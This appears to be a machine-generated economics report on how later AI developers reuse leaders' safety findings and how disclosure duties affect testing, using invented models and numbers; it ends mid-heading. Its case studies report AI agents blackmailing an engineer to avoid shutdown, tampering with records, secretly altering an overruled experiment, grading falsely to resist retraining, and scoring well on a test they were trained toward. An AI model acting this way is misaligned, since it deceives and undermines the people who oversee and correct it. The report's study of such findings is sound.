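# Safety testing by later AI developers and the mandated sharing of safety findings

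## What followers can reuse and why it may lower their testing

Safety testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the search for ways the system could cause harm and for changes that would prevent it. The developer that first builds or releases a given kind of system (the leader) is usually the first to pay for that search. Later developers (followers) can often use part of what the leader learned without paying for it, as oil companies can when a neighbour drills first and drug makers can when a rival runs the first clinical trial. This raises the questions of whether followers test less than society needs and how a law requiring developers to disclose or share their findings affects everyone's testing.

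A recent case shows what a follower has to decide. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published experiments in which AI models worked as agents in fictional workplaces, using tools such as email. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. A year later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributed Claude's misbehavior to Claude 4's safety training, which had consisted very largely of chat without tools and had left the model unprepared for work as an agent. The paper also described a remedy. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three staged temptations (blackmail, sabotaging research, framing someone for a crime). Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turned down similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the transcripts also included the assistant's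 ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

A second developer about to release an agent of similar ability can read about the scenarios, rates, diagnosis and training recipe for free. It could rerun the scenarios on its own model, or it could copy the training recipe, skip the scenarios and spend the money on investigating a danger that nobody has looked at yet. The sensible choice depends on how much of Anthropic's work applies to another developer's model.

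### Four kinds of safety finding

A safety finding is anything relevant to harm that a developer learns by testing. The blackmail case contains a result (22% of runs), a failure mode (an agent may resort to blackmail to avoid shutdown), a method (the staged scenarios and their scoring) and a fix (the training on reasons). The reuse share, *s*, is the fraction of the leader's testing, from 0 to 1, that also counts for the follower's system. It differs considerably among these four kinds of finding.

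Of the things later developers can reuse, test results carry over least well from one model to another. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran new scenarios on models from six developers, with 20 runs per model. In one scenario, a company founder asks an agent to tidy away the record of a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Models from the same developer also differed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash tampered in 13 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. In another scenario, an agent has objected to an experiment and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs, while the eleven other models did so in only 1 of their 220 combined runs. Twenty runs are too few to rank models with similar scores, but chance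 does not explain a gap between 0 and 20.

Broader tests support the same conclusion. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports average safety scores from 52.4% to 86.2% on the same test. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, all the models received the same safety label on only 0.35% of identical prompts, though unanimity is a strict standard that gets stricter with each model added.

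Knowledge of a failure mode carries over much better, because the follower needs it only to know where to look. Separately built models may also go wrong in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against one third by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same company, and higher still among the more accurate models. Because these were exam questions, the figure is only indirect evidence on risk correlation, meaning how far the safety of one developer's system predicts the safety of another's. The models probably agreed more on these questions than in the fraud scenario because they learn facts from much the same text, while each firm does its own safety training. A failure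 in one model is also usually better evidence about other models than a clean result is. Blackmail by Claude is a good reason to look for blackmail elsewhere, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6's clean record on the fraud scenario would have been no guide to DeepSeek V4's behavior.

Later developers can easily copy a testing method. Lynch and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool for running staged conversations and tasks, which any developer can use on a new model. But the copied test was fitted to other systems. Much of the work on the fraud scenario went into finding versions that would make Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 misbehave, so a low rate of misbehavior in a different model may mean only that nobody looked for a version that works on that model.

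Publishing a test can also make its results less reliable. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test and got its blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from that training the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A follower could also train on scenarios like those in a published test, deliberately or by accident, and get a good score without making its model much safer. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training predated the blackmail publication, so those models had never read about the scenario. A developer that trains on later internet text can't be sure that its model hasn't.

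Fixes are the hardest to judge. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other firms' base models may respond differently to the same training, and that undocumented details may matter. Lynch and colleagues report a small example from within one company. Claude models asked to grade transcripts in which another model had refused an order often returned a false label when told that the correct one would help train such refusals away. Defining the labels more strictly cut Claude Mythos Preview's false labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of cases. With the same wording, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time. A follower that copies a fix therefore saves the work of finding it but still has to check that it worked. The explanation behind a fix may be more useful than the procedure. For example, a developer whose safety training is all chat can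 recognise the gap without running any blackmail scenarios.

### Public goods, spillovers and free-riding

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less of it for others and nobody can be prevented from using it. A stable climate is the usual example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies the idea to AI and distinguishes the knowledge that safety research produces from the computing power, money and specialists needed to produce it. Those resources are scarce, and whoever controls them can withhold them, but the knowledge often behaves like a public good. However, some safety techniques also make AI systems more capable, which gives firms and governments a reason not to share those techniques. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) had already described the safety of AI systems as a public good and predicted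 that developers would leave it to one another to collect the training data that makes models safer.

The label "public good" fits a published finding better than an unpublished one. Any number of developers can use the blackmail scenarios at once, but Anthropic could have withheld them. If it had shared them only with members of an industry body, they would have been what economists call a club good, like a satellite network that serves only subscribers. A disclosure law can therefore turn a private or club good into a public one.

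When a follower benefits from the leader's testing without paying for it, the benefit is a spillover. Spillovers are a kind of externality, an effect on other people that the decision-maker neither pays for nor is paid for. Releasing an unsafe system creates a harmful externality. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate images, which cause victims harm that the developer does not bear. The social harm, *D*, is the total damage from an unsafe system, whoever bears it. The developer's private liability, *L*, is the part that falls on the developer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys the business of all of them. With three laboratories, each bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

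Free-riding means spending less because other people's spending provides part of the benefit. Whether a follower free-rides depends on how the leader's testing affects the value of its own. Two firms' testing efforts are strategic substitutes if more testing by one makes further testing less valuable to the other, and strategic complements if more testing by one makes further testing more valuable to the other. Results that hold for both systems are substitutes because the follower no longer needs to produce them itself. A published method is a complement because it makes the follower's own test cheaper to run. News of a failure mode that the follower had never thought to look for is also a complement. A single publication by the leader can therefore give the follower reasons to test both less and more.

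How rivals respond to one laboratory's caution can also depend on the market. In Gan's model, one laboratory slows down and its rivals choose their own speed in response. Starting from an even race among *N* laboratories, the rivals slow down too if the prize for winning is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each laboratory keeps whether it wins or loses. They speed up if the prize is smaller. With three laboratories, the dividing line is a prize of three times that value. The model holds safety effort fixed, so the formula does not describe testing, but it gives a reason not to assume that one laboratory's caution always makes the others careless, or always makes them careful.

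### When skipping a test is under-investment

A developer under-invests in testing if, given what people already know, more testing would prevent harm to society worth more than the testing would cost. So a follower that tests far less than the leader did may still be testing the right amount.

In an invented example, a test costs $2 million and is certain to catch a particular failure, which the developer could then repair for free. Unrepaired, the failure would do $100 million of damage (*D*), of which the developer would bear $60 million (*L*). If the chance of the failure is 5%, the test is worth $5 million to society and $3 million to the developer, so the developer runs it. Now suppose a leader publishes findings on a similar system.

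- If the findings lower the follower's estimate of the chance to 1%, the test is worth $1 million to society, less than it costs. A follower that skips it saves waste.
- If they lower the estimate only to 3%, the test is still worth $3 million to society but just $1.8 million to the follower, who skips it all the same.

The second follower under-invests in testing, partly because of the leader's finding. That partial answer left the follower with no private reason to run the test, even though the test was still worthwhile for society. A follower liable for the full $100 million would have run it.

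A late developer that tests little may be relying on the leader's work, or it may be hurrying to catch up. An outsider who compares only testing budgets can't tell which. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which was faster and gave them a chance to catch up.

It is also hard to say when a safety question has been answered. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release often fail to predict how a system behaves afterwards, and researchers have bypassed safety training merely by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A leader's clean result is therefore provisional even for its own model, and is weaker evidence about anyone else's. A follower that treats that result as settled is skipping a test whose outcome is still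 unknown.

### Publishing, reporting and sharing

What followers can reuse depends on how a developer shares its findings. Publication reaches rivals, customers and outside researchers, as well as anyone who would like to exploit a reported failure. A confidential report to a regulator doesn't spare followers duplicate work unless the regulator passes the content on, though it may still change the leader's conduct if officials act on bad results. Developers can also share findings directly with each other without making them public. Bengio and colleagues mention the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as one channel for this.

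Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to publish findings or report them to a regulator, while mandated sharing is a legal duty to let other developers have and use them. A company can disclose a failure rate without sharing the scenarios or the training data, so followers learn little more than that a problem exists. The European Union and California already require some disclosure of AI risks. The effect of publication also depends on what is published. In Gan's model, publishing capability findings completely and immediately slows the race to the pace that the laboratories would choose jointly, since nobody can get ahead. That result does not cover safety findings, whose publication Gan treats as a separate policy.

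The case for sharing is that it avoids duplicated work. Much safety research costs a lot to produce but little to reuse, so society benefits very little when a second developer repeats it from scratch. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) adds that rivals gain most from pooling their research when each brings skills the others lack.

Sharing safety findings can also weaken the incentive to produce them. The leader pays for findings that no longer set it apart, while the follower waits to receive them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that spillovers and upfront costs probably already leave exploratory safety research in short supply. It proposes making AI firms or their insurers fund the research jointly, so that those who benefit also pay. Even a finding that reaches everyone may improve safety less than it could, because developers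 can respond by moving faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if laboratories keep the same pace, but they race faster and it ends at 66%. These percentages are illustrative inputs and outputs, not forecasts. The faster race cancels about a quarter of the gain, which would still leave the better safety research well worth having.

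## A model of testing when findings can be reused

A leader's published findings save a follower money, but publishing them may give the leader a reason to test less. Whether society gains depends on how much the follower can reuse, how much business the leader loses to a better-informed rival, and how much of the damage from an unsafe system each firm would have to pay for. Economists had analyzed most of these effects by the mid-1990s, in studies of industrial research and public goods.

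### Research that helps rivals

Spence (1984), in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance*, studied firms whose research lowers their production costs and also leaks to competitors. The leak gives each firm less reason to pay for research, because competitors get part of the benefit. But it also means the industry needs less research to lower costs by a given amount, because firms don't have to repeat each other's work. A subsidy can restore firms' incentive to do research while preserving this saving.

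The standard formulas come from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to sell. One unit of a firm's research lowers its own unit cost by 1 and its rival's by β, a number between 0 and 1 that plays the same part as the reuse share *s*. If the firms choose separately, each does this much research:

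*x* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − β) / (4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

Here *a* − *A* is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the initial unit cost, *b* is how fast the price falls as sales rise, and γ is how fast research gets more expensive. With *a* − *A* = 10 and *b*γ = 3 (values chosen only for illustration), research per firm falls from 1.74 units when nothing leaks to 0.87 when everything does. If the firms set their research budgets jointly but still compete for customers, research per firm rises from 0.80 to 2.11 over the same range.

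At β = 0.5, firms do the same amount of research whether they set their budgets jointly or separately. Below 0.5, a firm's research mostly takes sales from its rival, so firms that coordinate do less of it; above 0.5, it helps the rival sell more, so they do more. At any value of β, both arrangements produce less research than is socially optimal. In a 1990 correction, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin added that when little research leaks to rivals, firms that don't cooperate at all come closest to the socially optimal amount.

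*Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1994) models two people who pay towards something both can use, with the second seeing what the first has paid. Suppose Ann would pay $12 if she were alone and Bob would pay $10. If they decide at the same time, Ann pays $12 and Bob pays nothing. If Ann goes first, she can pay nothing and leave Bob to pay his $10, which may suit her better than paying $12 herself. In this model, the total is never higher when people decide in sequence than when they decide at the same time, and it may be lower when the person who values the good most goes first.

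In both of these models, a firm or person can use someone else's contribution without effort. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, assumed instead that firms do research partly so they can learn from competitors and universities. A firm with no laboratory can't do much with a rival's published results. Economists call the ability to use outside knowledge absorptive capacity. If firms have to build this capacity through their own research, spillovers can increase the amount of research an industry does.

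### A leader, a follower and reusable findings

The following example combines these ideas. Both the example and its numbers are invented for this report. A leader does *x*₁ units of testing and releases its system. A follower sees the findings, does *x*₂ units of its own testing and releases a second system. Each unit of testing costs 1 (say, $1 million). Findings pass only from leader to follower. Amir and Wooders examined this arrangement for industrial research in *One-Way Spillovers, Endogenous Innovator/Imitator Roles and Research Joint Ventures*.

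The probability that the leader's system does serious harm is exp(−*x*₁). Without testing, harm is certain, and each unit of testing removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The probability for the follower's system is exp(−(*x*₂ + *s*·*x*₁)), because a fraction *s* of the leader's testing also counts for the follower.

If harm occurs, the developer bears *L*. The follower therefore wants to minimise *x*₂ + *L*·exp(−(*x*₂ + *s*·*x*₁)). Another unit of testing is worth buying as long as it saves more than 1 in expected liability, so the follower stops when *L* times its remaining risk equals 1. That gives

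*x*₂ = ln *L* − *s*·*x*₁

where ln is the natural logarithm. The leader has one more thing to consider. For every unit the follower reuses, the leader loses an amount *r* in profit, perhaps because the follower can release sooner. The follower gains what the leader loses, so *r* is a transfer and adds nothing to society's costs. But it makes each unit of testing cost the leader 1 + *rs* instead of 1, and the leader stops earlier:

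*x*₁ = ln(*L* / (1 + *rs*))

The cost to society is the cost of all testing plus the expected damage from both systems, or *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *D* × (the sum of the two probabilities). With *L* = 20 and *D* = 100, each developer bears a fifth of the damage it causes.

| Case | Leader's testing | Follower's testing | Leader's risk | Follower's risk | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5% | 5% | 15.99 |
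| Half reusable (*s* = 0.5, *r* = 0.4) | 2.81 | 1.59 | 6% | 5% | 15.40 |
| Fully reusable (*s* = 1, *r* = 1) | 2.30 | 0.69 | 10% | 5% | 18.00 |

Sharing helps in the middle row, where it saves 1.59 in testing and adds 1.00 in expected damage, but it hurts in the bottom row, where it saves 3.00 and adds 5.00.

The follower's final risk is 5% in all three rows, although its testing falls by more than three quarters from top to bottom. It stops testing at the level of safety that its own liability makes worthwhile, no matter who did the testing. That level is too low for society, which would want the follower to continue until its risk was 1%. Reaching 1% would take another ln 5, or 1.61, units of testing in every row, including the one without sharing. The follower's free-riding therefore grows from zero to 2.30 units while its under-investment stays the same, and all the added danger is in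 the leader's system.

Whether sharing lowers the cost to society depends more on the amount of business at stake than on the reuse share. If everything is reusable, sharing lowers the cost as long as *r* is below (*L*/*D*)·ln *L*, about 0.60. If half is reusable, the limit is about 0.66. The limit is this low because the developers bear so little of the damage. When the leader cuts its testing to protect its profits, society loses five times as much as the leader does from the extra accidents.

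Studies of ordinary research give some idea of how *r* works, though none measures it for safety testing. *Identifying Technology Spillovers* uses data on a large panel of American companies to try to separate what a firm gains from other firms' knowledge from what it loses to them as competitors. Estimates for American companies put the returns to society at two to three times those to the firm that paid, which suggests that the competitive effect is the smaller one. If it were larger, firms might even do too much research, since some of it would only move customers from one firm to another. Ceccagnoli, using a 1994 survey of American industrial research, found that imitation by rivals that also innovate discourages a firm's research, but less so where more of its rivals don't innovate at all. Leading AI developers use similar methods and sell to many of the same customers, so in their case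 a high reuse share may well come with a high *r*.

### Payments and safety floors

One remedy is to pay the leader. If the follower pays *f* for each unit it reuses, the leader's testing becomes

*x*₁ = ln(*L* / (1 + (*r* − *f*)*s*))

In the fully reusable case, a payment of *f* = 1 cancels the lost business. The leader goes back to 3.00 units of testing, the follower needs none of its own, and the cost to society falls from 18.00 to 13.00. The payment adds nothing to the cost to society because it only moves money between the two firms.

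A higher payment would lower the cost to society further. The lowest possible cost with full reuse is 6.30, which requires the leader to do 5.30 units and the follower none. Getting the leader to do that much takes a payment of 1.9 per unit. The follower would not agree to this, because by then a further unit is worth only 1.1 to it (1 in business gained and 0.1 in liability avoided). The highest payment that both firms would accept for the last unit is 1.5, which brings the leader to 3.69 units and the cost to society to 8.69. Negotiation between the firms thus accounts for the benefit that each gives the other, as joint research budgets do in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, but leaves out most of the benefit to potential victims. The rest of the incentive to test would have to come from public money, a compulsory price or greater liability.

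Some laws already make later firms compensate the first firm for its safety data. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that use a provider's AI system and either improve its safety themselves or pay the provider to do so.

The other remedy is a safety floor, which requires every developer to show a minimum level of safety. A floor of ln 100, or 4.61 units, reduces each system's risk to 1%. If developers can't reuse findings, the leader and the follower must each do 4.61 units of testing, and the cost to society is 11.21. If the regulator lets the follower count fully reusable findings towards the floor, only the leader has to test and the cost is 6.61, close to the minimum of 6.30. Most of the gain over the unregulated cases comes from the floor, and the rest comes from reuse, which avoids duplicate testing.

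The floor determines how much testing takes place but not who pays for it. With *r* = 1, the leader pays 4.61 for testing and loses another 4.61 in business to a follower that has paid nothing. Both firms would then rather go second, and each may delay its release to wait for the other's results. Combining the floor with a payment would reduce that problem. The floor's level and reach also matter. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes how a weak floor can make things worse when one firm builds on another's model.

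### Do spillovers leave safety research undersupplied?

The illustration suggests that limited liability can contribute more than free-riding to a shortage of safety research. When findings are fully reusable and *r* is zero, the leader loses no business by sharing. It does 3.00 units of testing, compared with the social optimum of 5.30. If it were liable for the whole damage of 100, it would do 4.61. Limited liability therefore explains 1.61 units of the gap, and the leader's disregard for the benefit to the follower explains the other 0.69.

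With nine followers, all able to reuse every finding, the socially optimal amount of testing by the leader is 6.91 units, because its findings would protect ten systems. A fully liable leader would still do 4.61. The 2.30-unit shortfall comes from benefits to others that the leader isn't paid for, and it is now larger than the liability gap. Spillovers are therefore a better explanation for a shortage of findings that many developers can use than for a shortage of tests fitted to one product.

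*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a similar distinction about AI safety research. Small improvements to established techniques, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, earn a return through the firm's own products. The article predicts too little exploratory research, such as work on systems designed so that engineers can prove them safe. Competition worsens this shortage when it leaves each firm with fewer sales over which to spread the upfront cost. The article also predicts that firms will spend heavily on frequent errors that customers notice, such as false statements by chatbots, because fixing them wins business, but will neglect the risk of rare catastrophes.

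As evidence, the article cites reports of rushed testing, OpenAI's closure of a team working on the control of future systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence is consistent with undersupply, but it doesn't show that spillovers are the cause. Firms would behave in much the same way if they bore only part of the damage or were in a hurry. The article's proposal for joint funding has a precedent in American car insurers, which run an institute that develops safety technology and rates cars in crash tests. Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in that remedy, though the economic argument doesn't depend on it.

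### When the leader can learn from the follower

In the model so far, the leader gains nothing from the follower's testing. In practice it can, for instance when a later developer discovers a weakness that the leader's model shares and the leader repairs it. If each firm's testing counts fully for both systems, the leader is in Ann's position. It knows that the follower will test until the risk is down to 5%. The leader's cost is 1.00 in expected liability if it does no testing, and 4.00 if it does the 3.00 units itself, so it leaves all the testing to the follower.

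With equal liabilities, this changes who tests but not the total amount of testing. If the follower bears only 15 of the damage and the leader bears 20, the total also falls. The follower stops at 2.71 units, which leaves both systems with a risk of 6.7%, compared with 5% if the firms had chosen at the same time. The leader still prefers to leave the testing to the follower, because its expected liability is then 1.33, while testing itself would cost it 4.00. It would test only if the follower's liability were below about 5.

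Partial reuse gives a milder result. If half of each firm's testing counts for the other and sharing loses neither firm any customers, the leader does 1.61 units of testing and the follower 2.19. The leader's risk is 6.7% and the follower's is 5%. If they had chosen at the same time, each would have done 2.00 units and had a risk of 5%. A leader can therefore test less because findings are reusable, even when sharing loses it no customers, provided that it expects to receive findings in return.

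Varian's analysis also implies that a leader that is unsure how much its follower cares about safety tends to contribute less, in the hope that the follower will do more. It implies too that each developer would like to subsidise the other's contributions, since a 10% subsidy buys a dollar's worth of work for ten cents. *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) found that people in the laboratory divide the work more equally than the theory predicts.

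Time limits how much testing a real leader can leave to the follower. In Varian's model, both people contribute before either benefits, but an AI developer that releases an untested system is exposed to liability until the follower's findings arrive. If half of that exposure comes before then, the leader does 2.30 units of testing with full reuse in both directions, rather than none. If a quarter does, it does 1.61. Doing no testing makes sense only for dangers that appear late, or when the next developer is very close behind.

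### When followers must test in order to learn

Now suppose, as Cohen and Levinthal did, that the follower has to do some testing before it can use the leader's. It might need engineers who understand the published method, or time to fit the scenarios to its own model, as Lynch and colleagues had to do with theirs. Suppose also that each unit of testing the follower does lets it use one unit of the leader's, so each of the follower's units counts twice. The leader has done 3.00 units and loses no business by sharing them.

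A follower that could reuse everything without effort would do no testing and would have a risk of 5%. One that has to test to learn does 1.84 units of testing and reaches 2.5%. It ends up safer because one unit of testing now gives as much protection as two did before. The cost to society is 12.34, against 13.00 with effortless reuse. The extra testing lowers this cost because the follower would otherwise have done too little.

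The follower still does less than the 3.00 units it would have done without findings. Findings can raise a follower's testing above what it would have done without them only if it had little reason to test in the first place. A firm with a liability of only 1.2, for example, would do 0.18 units alone and 0.44 if each unit counted twice. A developer that thought a danger too unlikely to be worth much testing would also test more if it then received a good method for detecting it.

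Later theory supports the general point. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers*, credit Cohen and Levinthal with showing that spillovers can turn firms' research efforts into complements. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that do both joint and separate research. In the model, information shared for the joint project also improves the separate work. When two firms compete, joint research makes up between 20% and 80% of the total, and its share rises as more information leaks.

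The difference also affects the leader's reasons to share. An accident at one company can damage a whole industry. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American reactor operators concluded that their reputations depended on one another and set up a body to police safety. A leading AI developer might share findings for the same reason. But findings that replace the follower's own testing make its system safer only if they go beyond what the follower would have done alone. Otherwise, they only save it money. A leader worried about an accident at another company has more to gain from sharing methods that make the follower's testing more effective.

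### How fixed is the rate of reuse?

The illustration's weakest assumption is that each unit of the leader's testing replaces *s* units of the follower's, where *s* is constant and known to both. Developers have no such number, and a single *s* averages over results, methods and fixes, which differ greatly in how much they carry over.

Mistakes about *s* can do more damage than the leader's loss of incentive. If the follower in the bottom row of the table treats all the findings as reusable when only half are, it still does 0.69 units of testing and believes that its risk is 5%, but its true risk is 15.8%. The cost to society rises from 18.00 to 28.81. Under the safety floor, if the regulator and the follower both make this mistake, the follower does no testing, its risk is 10% instead of 1%, and the cost to society is 15.61. If they had known the true share, the follower would have done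 2.30 units and the cost would have been 8.91. A floor that accepts reused findings therefore needs some check that they apply to the new system.

A follower tests more if it knows it is uncertain how many of the leader's findings apply. Suppose the leader has done 3.00 units of testing and the findings are equally likely to apply fully or not at all. On average half of them apply, but the follower does 2.35 units, compared with 1.50 if it knew that exactly half applied. The outcome is so much worse when nothing carries over that this possibility has the most influence on the follower's decision. Vague disclosures may therefore save careful followers little testing and lead careless ones to test too little.

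The reuse share *s* also depends on what developers do. In their 1990 correction, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin listed three influences on how much research leaks between firms: basic research leaks more than applied development, standardised products make it easier to use other firms' results, and members of a joint project learn more than outsiders. Each has a counterpart in AI. A leader that must share its findings can concentrate on tests that fit only its own product, or describe its methods too briefly for anyone to repeat them. The duty to share would then lower *s* and reduce the expected savings.

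Testing doesn't always come in small units either. In the table, the follower's risk stays at 5% because the follower can buy exactly as much testing as it wants. When a test is all-or-nothing, like the $2 million one in the earlier example, a partial finding can leave the follower's system more dangerous than no finding at all.

Two firms' efforts do not necessarily add up, either. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares cases in which safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the greatest effort, or on the smallest. If two developers run the same tests on similar models, the second run adds little, so safety depends on the greatest effort. If attackers can get what they want from whichever system has the worst protection, safety depends on the smallest effort. The leader then has no reason to do less in the hope that the follower will make up the difference, since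 the follower will at most match it. But the leader also has no reason to do more than the developer that cares least. Repeating a test also has some value that the illustration leaves out, because a second team may catch the first team's mistakes.

Recent models of AI races leave out reuse, so they don't settle how much of this applies to AI developers. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI, while the safe level of capability rises at a fixed rate regardless of what they do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses an exponential safety curve like the one here, but safety depends on time instead of testing, and every developer learns at the same fixed rate. It also sketches an extension in which a developer learns faster by spending more, with diminishing returns, but gains nothing from another developer's spending.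 Neither model can therefore show whether a follower would test less after reading a leader's findings, or whether the leader would test less because it expected the follower to read them.

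## How a duty to disclose changes the decision to test

A leader that must publish its findings gives followers results they can reuse, but it can no longer keep bad news to itself. If bad news would lead to large enough fines, lost sales or delays, the leader may prefer not to look for it. Economists have studied this problem since at least the 1980s, mostly for firms that sell ordinary products.

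### Why a firm may prefer not to know

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) concluded in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if the law makes disclosure mandatory. They found this result paradoxical. It arises from how buyers interpret a seller's silence.

Suppose buyers will pay 100 for a product they know is safe and nothing for one they know is unsafe. The product has a 60% chance of being safe, and the firm can find out whether it is by running a test that costs 5. The law requires the firm to publish any test result. If the firm doesn't test, buyers pay 60. If it tests, it has a 60% chance of selling the product for 100 and otherwise gets nothing. Its revenue still averages 60, but the cost of the test reduces its average earnings to 55, so the firm doesn't test.

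Without the law, the firm can keep quiet about a bad result. If buyers assumed that a silent firm hadn't tested, they would pay 60 for its product. The firm could then test, charge 100 after a good result and 60 after a bad one, and earn 79 on average after paying for the test. But buyers can work this out, and once they expect the firm to test, they take silence to mean that the product failed and pay nothing. The firm now has to test to sell anything, and it earns 55 on average. It would be better off under the law, because buyers would believe that a silent firm hadn't tested and would pay 60.

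Society doesn't always gain from the extra test. If an unsafe product is merely worthless, the 5 spent on the test is wasted, because the test changes only who buys what and at what price. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that only provides foreknowledge from information that can raise something's value. He concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to acquire information, and that sellers should have a duty to disclose.

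The answer changes if the product can hurt people who didn't buy it. Suppose an unsafe product does 30 of damage to outsiders, so that selling it untested causes 12 of damage on average. A test that costs 5 and keeps unsafe products off the market now gives society a net saving of 7, but the duty to disclose stops the firm from running it. The test is worth its cost to society whenever an unsafe product would do more than 12.5 of damage. The argument against a duty is therefore most serious for products whose dangers fall on outsiders, as many of the dangers of AI do.

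### When buyers can't interpret silence

Buyers in this example know that the test is cheap, so they infer that a silent firm has tested and found a danger. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes instead that the cost of testing varies from firm to firm and that buyers can't observe it. They therefore can't tell whether a silent firm found a danger or never tested.

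In the example, suppose that half of all firms can test at a cost of 5 and the other half can't afford to test. Without a duty to disclose, buyers will pay about 43 for a silent firm's product. A firm that discovers its product is unsafe says nothing and sells it at that price. Firms test more than they would under the duty, but outsiders are no safer, because every unsafe product still reaches the market.

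Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information firms already have, but firms collect more information when they are free to stay silent. Voluntary disclosure can be better if the extra testing reveals enough good products that people would otherwise have bought too little of. This argument is weak where the main purpose of testing is to find dangerous products.

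The duty doesn't end all testing in their model either. A firm that knows how harmful its product is can set a price to match, so a cheap enough test is still profitable. But testing is usually worth less to the firm than to society, because buyers keep part of the benefit.

Their model also leaves out the followers. In it, each firm makes a different product, and one firm's results have no bearing on another's. Polinsky and Shavell made this assumption deliberately, because otherwise each firm would have to consider how its disclosures affected the others. A leading AI developer does have to consider those effects. Under a duty to disclose, it can no longer stay silent about its results, and it also loses some business to its followers (the *r* of the previous section). A bad result might also hurt the followers, if customers took it as evidence about similar systems, and that would make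 publishing it less damaging to the leader.

### Repairs, liability and a duty to test

The duty to disclose does much less damage if the firm in the example can repair the product, instead of only publishing or hiding a bad result. With free repairs, a firm that tests always ends up with a safe product and earns 95, compared with 60 if it doesn't test. Even under the duty, testing is more profitable than not testing as long as a repair costs less than 87.5. So the duty mainly discourages firms from looking for dangers that they couldn't fix cheaply. Anthropic, for example, could publish its models' blackmail rates together with a training method that lowered them. A developer has less to gain from documenting a danger that it can't remove without making its product less useful, such as a model's skill at breaking into computer systems.

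Polinsky and Shavell show that a duty to disclose makes no difference to testing under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product does, however careful it was. Buyers who know they will get full compensation don't care about test results, so the firm gains nothing by hiding them. In the example with 30 of damage to outsiders, a firm liable to everyone would earn 48 by selling an untested product and 55 by testing the product and withdrawing it if it failed, so it would test with or without a duty to disclose.

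Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care, and Polinsky and Shavell expect firms to take enough care to avoid paying. Buyers then bear the remaining harm themselves, so test results matter to them and bad results reduce the firm's sales, just as they do without liability.

Strict liability solves the problem only if the firm bears enough of the damage. If the firm in the example owed buyers nothing and had to pay for less than 12.5 of the 30 in damage that outsiders suffer, it would still prefer not to test under a duty to disclose. The developers in the previous section's illustration bore only a fifth of the damage they caused.

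The most direct remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure. A firm that must do both earns 55 and sells only safe products. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose wouldn't reduce testing if a government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but no longer, and don't have to test whether the smoke is poisonous.

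A duty to test therefore closes the gap only for dangers that the regulator has thought of. A developer could run every required test and still choose not to look for new dangers. This limitation matters more for AI than for bicycles, because AI developers keep discovering new kinds of failure. Still, requiring tests for known dangers is much better than only requiring developers to publish whatever they happen to find. The rules now in force for AI developers should be judged partly by whether they require both testing and publication.

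The effect of a duty to disclose also depends on whether someone can discover what a firm knows. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can, at least some of the time. If it can't, a firm can test in private and publish only the good results, and the duty changes little.

### Why efficient fines and bans can discourage the search for harm

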